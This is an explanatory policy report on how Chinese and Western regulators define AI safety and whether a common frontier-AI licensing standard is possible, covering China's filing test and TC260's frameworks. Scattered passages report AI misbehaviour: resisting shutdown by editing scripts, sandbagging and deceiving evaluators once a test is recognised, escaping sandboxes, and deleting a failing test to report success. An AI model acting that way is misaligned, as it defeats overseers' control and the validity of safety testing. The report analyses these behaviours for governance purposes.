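# Chinese and Western Conceptions of AI Safety and the Prospect of a Common Licensing Standard

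## What is a common licensing standard, and why does the meaning of "safety" matter to it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A licence for frontier AI would be a public authority's permission to train or release such a model, valid only while the developer (the licensee) meets certain conditions. A common licensing standard would set the same safety conditions for licensees in several states, so a laboratory in Hangzhou would have to meet the same requirements as one in San Francisco. No group of states has adopted such a standard. Anyone drafting one would soon have trouble with the word "safety", because Chinese and Western governments both regulate AI in its name but mean partly different things by it.

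### Licences and standards

Proposals to license frontier AI go back to 2023. That year *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argued that voluntary certification would probably not be enough. It argued that a government might have to make safety standards binding and punish breaches, or license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development. Whether a licence covers deployment alone or development as well makes a large practical difference. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argued that rules might have to cover both stages, because once a model exists nobody can fully rule out its theft or unauthorised use.

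Licensing had powerful supporters at first. US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included it in a joint framework for AI regulation, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI also openly advocated it before the federal government turned against rules that might slow AI down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS.

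Licensing came back in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back a new one. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounted that two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month because of the government. By August, ARI (2026) was complaining that officials regularly blocked releases on "unspecified criteria". Developers in that position need permission to release a model but cannot know what they must do to get it.

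A licensing standard consists of a requirement, a test of whether the model meets it, a pass mark, and a consequence for falling short. One example is China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of it by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard requires a model's output to avoid 31 listed risks, from incitement to subvert the state to defamation. The test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the pass mark is 90 per cent of sampled answers. The consequence comes from outside the standard, which supports the work of officials who handle filing, the procedure in which a provider submits a safety assessment before offering certain generative AI services to the public.

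American proposals have tended to be vaguest on these points. When OpenAI published a framework for federal legislation in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that it described the override of state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to a licence condition in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This specifies what the tests would cover but not what would count as failing one.

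### Why several states might want the same one

The case for common rules rests partly on harms that cross borders. Trager and colleagues point out that people anywhere can reach a model online, that thieves can copy it, and that a biological agent designed with its help could be released far away. Strict licensing in one country therefore only partly protects its citizens. Another worry is that a government that suspects its rivals of going easy on their developers will be tempted to do the same, with each relaxation making the next easier to justify.

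Companies have their own reasons to want a common standard. Adapting a product to many sets of rules costs money, and a firm under strict rules would rather its competitors faced them too. Trager and colleagues note that this wish for a level playing field is thought to have helped persuade American industry to support the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. They add that one highly visible AI disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, much as Chernobyl and Fukushima turned people against nuclear power.

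Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify states and leave each state to regulate its own firms, so regulation would not have to be identical everywhere. They would limit the common rules to minimum practices against shared risks, and they see threats to public safety as the most likely area of agreement. This limit is hard to apply because they also count AI-written propaganda among the harms that cross borders, and a government that fears foreign propaganda could ask why the common rules should leave it out.

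### Two inspectors and one model

Suppose two governments license the same model on the condition that it "must be safe". The first inspector takes this to mean that the model's answers must be acceptable. She asks it 2,000 questions, many about politics, ethnicity and religion, and fails it because 15% of the answers contain something on her list of forbidden content, such as an argument for a province's independence. The second inspector takes the condition to mean that the model must not help cause a disaster. He asks biologists to try to extract instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and engineers to watch for attempts by the model to copy itself off its servers. The biologists get no instructions and the engineers see no attempts, so he passes the model.

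The inspectors may well swap verdicts on a model that deflects every political question but coaches its user through growing the pathogen. Neither inspector has made a mistake, and further testing would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what the licence forbids rather than what the model does.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) puts the scale at roughly dozens of casualties or more, or billions of dollars of damage. It finds this consistent with both the top tier of China's relief plan for natural disasters and the definition in Senate Bill 53, California's frontier AI law. The Chinese plan was written for floods and earthquakes, so the match proves little about AI policy, but it does suggest that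 Chinese and Western regulators need not disagree over how much harm counts as catastrophic.

The simpler route to such an event is misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and a model helps, for instance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other route is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, can cause loss of control but can also occur without it. For example, a programming assistant that deletes a failing test to report success is misaligned, but a programmer who notices and restores the test is still in control.

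### Anquan

The first inspector's reading of "safe" comes naturally in Chinese, where the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose. The word appears twice in the title of the 2025 standard, in the terms for "cybersecurity" and "safety requirements". CSET's translator explains in a footnote that the Chinese issuers' own English title used "security", but that CSET chose "safety" in most places because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, while "security" would suggest deliberate abuse or sabotage. The translation uses "security" in passages about separating computing environments or patching devices.

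That rule is reasonable for a translator, but it does not help the two inspectors. The footnote's test puts helping a terrorist grow a pathogen under "security", because it is deliberate abuse, and an off-message answer about Chinese history under "safety", because nobody planned it. An English-speaking specialist in AI safety would probably put the pathogen first on the list and leave the history answer off. The distinction that matters for a licence is between preventing catastrophes and controlling content, and neither "safety" nor "security" captures it.

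Other translators have rendered the Chinese word differently. TC260, the Chinese committee behind the standard, alternates between "safety" and "security" within a single list of principles in its English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The state newspaper China Daily called the same document a framework on AI "security" in *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024). Sheehan, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open, because the word can cover extreme risks, the hacking of models, and content security, which is the regulatory aim of keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of training data and model output.

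Context often settles the meaning. Sheehan reads the "safety/security evaluations" in China's early rules on recommendation algorithms as checks on content, because the rules were written to control content. When Communist Party leaders called in July 2024 for oversight of AI *anquan*, they listed it with disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and Sheehan concludes that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind. Ignoring context is risky. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", and warns that this belief "deserves caution". Both can be partly right, because some Chinese documents do address the risks Clark means, but the shared word is poor evidence of which documents do.

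### Who writes the rules, and how far they bind

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts China's main AI safety standards. It works under three government bodies, according to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The most important of these for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, guides TC260's work on AI and runs the filing procedure. The CAC's director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The CAC's responsibility for both censorship and model assessments helps explain why the two share a vocabulary.

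TC260 itself draws on a wider range of organisations. In spring 2026 it set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements and has no power to license them. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office under the AI Act, the Union's main AI law.

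The texts these bodies issue differ greatly in legal force, so treating them as equivalent would be misleading. Laws and regulations are binding. China's Interim Measures of 2023, a CAC regulation, require providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass an assessment before release. Mandatory standards are also binding, and they set detailed technical requirements. SESEC reports that TC260 is working on two for AI, one for human-like companion services and one for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks for a user. The draft for agents covers human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Some of those consulted have objected that binding rules are premature while the definition of an agent remains unclear.

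The 2025 standard, GB/T 45654, is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates, so it binds nobody by itself. Providers still have good reason to follow it because officials use it in filing, although CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) doubts how far companies will do so as they rush to release new models. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a rough counterpart. Signing it is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties, and those who don't sign must show this some other way.

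Guidance is weaker still. TC260's Framework, updated in 2025, is guidance, though it does discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 are "principle-based and reference" material. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) makes clear that the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and several AI companies released in October 2026, is also voluntary.

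China already has many of the elements of a licensing system, including an assessment before release and a numerical pass mark, but Zhang and colleagues find that its rules mainly target content and security harms and do little to prevent catastrophe. California and New York, by contrast, have passed laws about catastrophic risk. Those laws require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which the developers write themselves. ARI objects that no American law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate.

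### The open question

No multilateral licensing regime exists, and diplomacy has done little to prepare for one. In mid-2026, Asia Society could name only one concrete understanding on AI between Washington and Beijing, the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November, the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical ways of checking shared safety commitments still needed more research and testing.

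Who defines the terms also matters. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that Anthropic's Mythos model was judged potentially catastrophic mostly by standards that American institutions had written for American products. A better translation of *anquan* would not resolve that complaint. However, instead of trying to agree on "safety" as a whole, negotiators could write a common standard for catastrophic risk alone and leave every other requirement, including those on political content, to national law. Could licensed developers in rival states share such a standard, and what would each side have to give up to get it?

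## What must a Chinese developer show before offering a model to the public?

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must convince two levels of the CAC that the chatbot's answers are acceptable. It submits a safety assessment, supporting documents and test accounts so that officials can question the model themselves. The main guide to the assessment is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) gives in full in English. The standard developed from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. TC260-003 already told providers to assess themselves by its rules and submit the report when they filed.

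### Which services must file

Article 17 of the Interim Measures imposes the duty to file. It covers services that could sway public opinion or that have "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they could bring people together to act. An earlier draft would have required every provider of generative AI to the public to apply for an assessment (Library of Congress, 2023).

The narrower wording still covers all the usual chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by the pseudonymous Bit Wise. The paper draws on interviews from spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the procedure.

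The Interim Measures do not cover research or internal tools. As the independent researcher Hogue-Spears points out in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, they regulate the service and not the model. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without filing anything. This exemption makes sense for controlling content, since an answer the public never sees cannot sway public opinion, but less sense for catastrophic risk, since thieves can copy a model before its release.

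Companies that build a product on somebody else's filed model go through a lighter procedure called registration, handled by the local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to the latest official count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Bit Wise puts the number of filings at 190 in August 2024, so the total has grown more than sixfold in a little over two years. Products already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

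### From application to filing number

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a short guide from the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, sets out the procedure for companies in the city. The company first gets a form from the provincial CAC office. It then tests its own model and assembles the file, which includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for its data annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. (Registration needs no assessment report.) The company also sets up two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without, so officials can see what the model produces without those filters.

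The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If satisfied, it sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again, carries out its own technical review and issues a filing number. A company that fails at the provincial stage revises its documents or model in line with the office's comments and resubmits, but one that fails at the national stage has to start the filing again.

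The government publishes only successful filings, so how often companies fail is unknown. One lawyer told Bit Wise that companies can't really fail, since they can always adjust their model and try again, although some may repeat this process for a long time. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had filed. This figure is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have wanted to put them online.

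Scholars have disagreed about whether this process amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers saw many firms merely register their assessments with local offices, and Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for chatbots and similar products, because officials test these before launch and can keep them offline. The lawyers also warned that the procedure kept changing and that one company's experience might differ from another's, which would matter to a foreign licensee.

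### What goes into the model

The standard's first requirements concern training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a commercial supplier or an open dataset, the developer must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must sample the data again and apply the same limit. The phrase "illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, including less obvious ones such as copyright infringement and age discrimination.

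The developer must filter even data from an acceptable source. An assessor draws at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio and video) and inspects them by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. Software then checks at least 10% of the whole collection, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The developer may use data from outside mainland China, including from Hong Kong and Taiwan, if it combines this "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

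### The 31 risks

Appendix A sorts the risks into five groups. The first consists of eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", and three of these are plainly political:

- inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability

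The other five are promoting terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, promoting violence or pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else Chinese law prohibits. Harming the country's image and promoting terrorism thus belong to the same group, and the standard sets the same minimum number of test questions for both.

The nine discrimination risks cover ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health and an "other" category. The five commercial risks include infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets and unfair competition. Seven more concern the rights of other people, such as their health, reputation, privacy and personal information. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and answers that don't help the user, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information or automatic control.

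Appendix B sets minimum numbers of test questions and blocked keywords for each risk, which add up as follows.

| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none set |
| Rights of others | 7 | 140 | none set |
| Special services | 2 | 40 | none set |
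| Sum of the minimums | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 |
| Required overall | | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The developer must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly. These figures have a weaker status than the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers, because those two are requirements in the main text, while the standard labels Appendix B "for reference".

Officials may expect more than the minimum. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the regulator made companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The figures come from unnamed sources and predate the current standard, but they are at least ten times its minimums.

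### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a text-only chatbot and writes exactly 2,000 test questions. It needs 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups (850 in total) and 20 for each of the other 14 (280 in total). Three quarters of these 1,130 questions are about values and discrimination. The developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

An assessor draws at least 1,000 of the 2,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and reads the answers. The assessor also runs at least 1,000 through an automated check that uses keywords and classification models. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before filtering, so users of the finished service should see fewer bad answers than the test allows.

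The pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can do very badly on one of them and still pass. If the bank holds only the minimum 50 questions on subversion, about 25 will turn up in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and made no other mistake would score 97.5%.

A separate test of refusals is stricter. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 risks involving values and discrimination. The assessor tries at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95%, or 285 out of 300. Only about 12 of the 300 questions need concern subversion, so a model could answer all of them and still pass, though officials with their own test accounts would presumably notice.

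An average like this is tolerable for defamation or stereotyping, where each bad answer does limited damage and a better model gives fewer of them. But one complete set of instructions for growing a pathogen could be enough to enable a catastrophe, so a catastrophic-risk test could not simply reuse the 90% mark.

The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model must *not* refuse. These must cover nine topics about China, including the political system, ethnicity, history and the country's "heroic martyrs". They must also cover gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse at most 15 of 300 sampled questions. With at least 20 questions on each Chinese topic, a bank of 500 contains at least 180, so a model that avoided all nine topics would refuse about 108 of the 300. The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which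 is a more demanding form of content control than a list of banned words.

### The technical parts

Some of the standard's requirements are common security practices. Developers must regularly audit the code and frameworks they build on, and inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They must monitor what users type for attempts to hijack the model or steal data. To prevent leaks and improper access, they must keep the systems that train the model separate from those that answer users, either on different machines or through barriers such as separate virtual networks.

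These measures would also belong in a standard for catastrophic risk. A backdoor could let a saboteur take over a model that many people depend on, and separate systems make it harder for an attacker who breaks into the public service to reach the training environment. But the checks are fairly weak. For backdoors, the assessor reviews the developer's technical plans and the records of its searches for them. Nobody plants a backdoor to test whether the developer would catch it, and there is no equivalent of the 90% mark.

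Other duties continue for as long as the service runs. The provider needs enough monitoring staff for its size, a channel for complaints, and a published rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. It must also reassess the model after an important update. A model that runs on a phone must include its own keyword library and keep safety logs that it can upload or export. These continuing duties are a useful precedent for licensing.

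### What a pass establishes

The list of 31 risks does not mention help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capability or loss of control. An assessor could stretch the listed risks to cover some of this, since a recipe for a nerve agent might count as endangering another person's health or as content that the law prohibits. But the health risk requires a minimum of only 20 questions, and all of them could be about crash diets and fake cures.

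Loss of control is harder to place on the list, because the list describes faults in training data and answers. A model might copy itself to another server, or switch off a monitoring tool during a task, without producing any forbidden text.

A pass is therefore good evidence only that, on questions the developer wrote, no more than a tenth of the sampled answers contained listed content, that the model refused and answered roughly the questions it should, and that the company kept the right records. It does not show whether a trained chemist, given a week, could get a synthesis route out of the model, or how the model behaves when it works alone with software tools. A fail reveals just as little about catastrophic risk, because 101 discriminatory answers are enough for a model to fail.

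In its summary in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET similarly found that the May 2024 draft addressed some cybersecurity concerns but was mainly about content the Party finds objectionable. CSET's examples include criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, pornography, bullying and copyright infringement. Many democratic governments also object to most of these, so it would be wrong to treat everything in the Chinese test as political censorship.

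### Enforcement

The CAC acts against services that skip the procedure. In April 2026 it began a campaign against abuses of AI, and its first targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. By July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and taken down nine open datasets, according to the CAC's own account, carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei's app store had added a check for filing, which gives the rule some force even when officials aren't checking.

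The second phase focused on how people use AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports action against more than 2,400 additional sites and apps. The published cases include vulgar AI remakes of *Journey to the West*, fake disaster footage, celebrity impersonations and chatbots with pornographic dialogue. Services that refused to fix the problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

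Both accounts count the regulator's actions, which shows that it is active but not how many services comply. Neither gives the number of services punished specifically for failing to file. The closest either comes to mentioning a catastrophic risk is a line in the July report crediting the developer MiniMax with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

CSET doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. This doubt applies most strongly to the rule on updates, which calls for a new assessment after each "important" update. The standard does not define "important", and the company carries out the assessment itself. A developer racing to release its next version has a strong incentive to call its changes minor.

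There may be little to enforce on dangerous capabilities. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) said that the Chinese government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. The contributor's example was Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), which Moonshot released apparently without close scrutiny. This is an outsider's impression, and the contributor added that developers talk to regulators informally and would probably mention a worrying capability before release. A foreign government would have no record of these conversations to inspect.

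Hogue-Spears thinks Beijing could close the gap quickly, because extending the assessment from content to capabilities needs "no new legal theory, only new standards". Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities in the existing filing, and regulators would attach conditions on who may use the model. The legal point seems right, since Article 17 requires a security assessment without confining it to content. Testing would have to change more, because keyword lists and banks of 2,000 questions are of little use for finding out whether a model can break into a power grid. The CAC would need people who know how to test for that ability.

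## How does China's official thinking treat catastrophic risk from AI?

The filing test leaves out catastrophic risk, but TC260, the committee behind the test, has covered that risk since 2024 in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework, updated every September, lists AI risks and suggests remedies for companies and regulators. All three versions so far include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The framework is voluntary, but it is a detailed official record of the dangers Chinese regulators think worth preparing for, and its language on the worst of them has become much more concrete in two years.

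### Version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts 26 risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as biased training data or hidden backdoors. Application risks come from how people use it, and range from leaked office secrets to automated cyberattacks.

Weapons of mass destruction belong to the second class. TC260 warned that AI could greatly lower the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It proposed that developers keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data and get better at tracing the end use of their systems. Tracing is practical when a company runs a model on its own servers, but much less so when other people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

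TC260 listed loss of control last of its 26 risks, under "ethical risks", just after the risk that AI might upset traditional views on employment, fertility and education. The heading placed loss of control "in the future", and the entry described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people.

The phrase "loss of control" also appears earlier in the list with a more ordinary meaning, for AI in traffic or medicine that malfunctions because of misuse or an attack. In version 2.0, TC260 also applied it to weapons, writing of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields, meaning that dangerous knowledge could spread. A treaty drafter who searched these documents for "loss of control" would therefore find passages about malfunctions and the spread of weapons knowledge,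 as well as passages about AI escaping human control.

Version 1.0 did not rank its risks by severity. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's commentary, contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels with different duties for each. But the firm also noted a proposal for future rules to single out systems whose computing and reasoning capacity exceeded a threshold that had yet to be set.

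### Version 2.0

The second version, released on 15 September 2025, added a third class called derivative risks, which covers what widespread use of AI does to society and the environment, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* credits version 1.0 with all three classes, but the text of 1.0 has only two.)

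TC260 now explained how AI might create a CBRN weapons risk. Training a model on huge amounts of text gives it knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. Terrorists might get at that knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement of the problem. However, TC260 had improved its explanation of the danger more than its remedies. One remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0.

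Loss of control had come last in an earlier list, but a new appendix on trustworthy AI began with the principle that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the attention to extreme risks was one of the most important changes in the new version.

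Sheehan and Singer also found the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. A flaw in one such model can spread to every product that others build on it, and criminals can retrain a model for their own purposes. TC260 proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread, which does not address criminal use.

Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on three factors: what the AI is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. These factors suit a bank's chatbot better than a frontier model. Suppose a few dozen laboratories use a model to design proteins, and the model could also help somebody design a toxin. Its purpose is legitimate and it has few users, so two of the three factors point to a low grade. Only "intelligence" might capture the danger, but a very intelligent model is not necessarily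 good at designing toxins. A licence aimed at catastrophe would need a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

### Version 3.0

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports. Two research and technical bodies, one of them part of the CAC, helped draft it, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the update in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that an AI agent's actions on a network can now have effects in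 the physical world.

The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models and algorithms are learning, optimising and recursively improving on their own. It adds that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology outrun human foresight and control. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes this as a warning that AI "may" show a self-accelerating trend, but the Chinese text states that the trend has already appeared (已显现出).

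The most striking addition is an entry on models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to unnamed industry reports:

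- Some models kept working after a user ordered them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems in order to raise their scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and also the validity of safety tests. The threat to testing affects China's own filing procedure, and would affect a common licensing standard just as badly, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could reach the 90% pass mark and still be unsafe in use.

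The entries on cyberattacks are also blunter than in version 1.0, where people launched the attacks and AI only made them easier. TC260 now describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack on its own, carries out the attack and, in a severe case, causes a large-scale incident without warning.

TC260's statement of principles also changed. In 2024 it promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The equivalent sentence in 2026 adds risks to "human survival and development". Another passage calls for active study of "consensus guidelines" (共识性准则) for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. This call is a single clause in a very long sentence, and it does not define catastrophic risk or specify who would have to agree. Still, a Chinese official who wanted to negotiate common rules on catastrophic risk could cite it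 as authority.

Version 3.0 keeps the three classes:

| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Technical flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | False answers, biased data, deception of evaluators |
| Application | Mistakes, misuse and malicious use | Hijacked agents, robots that injure people, autonomous cyberattacks |
| Derivative | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI that escapes human control |

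Loss of control now spans several classes of risk. The final outcome counts as a derivative risk, but deception and resistance to shutdown count as inherent risks, alongside ordinary engineering faults. This is progress for licensing, because a developer can test a model for a technical fault but would find it hard to know what to do about a future "ethical risk".

### Values, illegal output and chips

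These documents address catastrophic risk alongside many other concerns. Version 1.0 listed threats to "ideological security" among the dangers of AI-generated content. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that attackers can use malicious instructions to bypass a model's safeguards and make it produce illegal information. That information might be a recipe for a nerve agent or an essay calling for the end of one-party rule. Chinese law prohibits both, and the entry does not distinguish between them.

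The word "alignment" causes a similar difficulty. TC260 worries that false or biased training data will interfere with a model's "values alignment" (价值观对齐) and could lead to illegal output. The entry does not specify whose values it means, but it probably means "socialist core values", since violations of these make up the first group of risks in the filing test. An American alignment researcher is more likely to ask whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, whatever those are. A model that has reliably learned to praise the Communist Party because its developers wanted it to is aligned in both senses, but one that faithfully follows a dissident developer's intentions is aligned only in the American researcher's sense.

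The 17 inherent risks that TC260 lists in version 3.0 include foreign export controls as well as the deception of evaluators. Under supply-chain safety, TC260 accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software, tools and services. A Chinese negotiator could therefore present a request for American chips as a safety measure without departing from the official text. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who expect Beijing to do roughly that, using talks on AI safety as a cover for complaints about export controls.

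China does not object to export controls in general. Version 1.0 already called for developers to comply with such rules when supplying models abroad. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing research organisation Concordia AI, devoted an issue to China's own new controls on AI exports.

TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the "starting point and end goal". Version 1.0 used nearly the same phrases. The phrases leave unclear which goal should give way when the two conflict, for instance when a company wants to release a powerful model before testing is finished. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to safety, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

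### How guidance becomes a rule

In the CCTV interview, Wen said that version 3.0 is not mandatory. He called it a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can use when they supervise a company, and added that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. A company cannot be fined solely for falling short of the framework, but the framework still has some force in China because developers need the regulator's approval to launch a chatbot and so have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

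In a fuller transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer added that version 3.0 sets out prohibited conduct and "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. Wen replied that safety measures should tighten as risk rises and loosen as it falls, and that this would not hold innovation back.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carries his remarks and those of Li Yangchun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang's list covers security weaknesses, and a developer could fix all of them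 without learning whether its model can help build a weapon.

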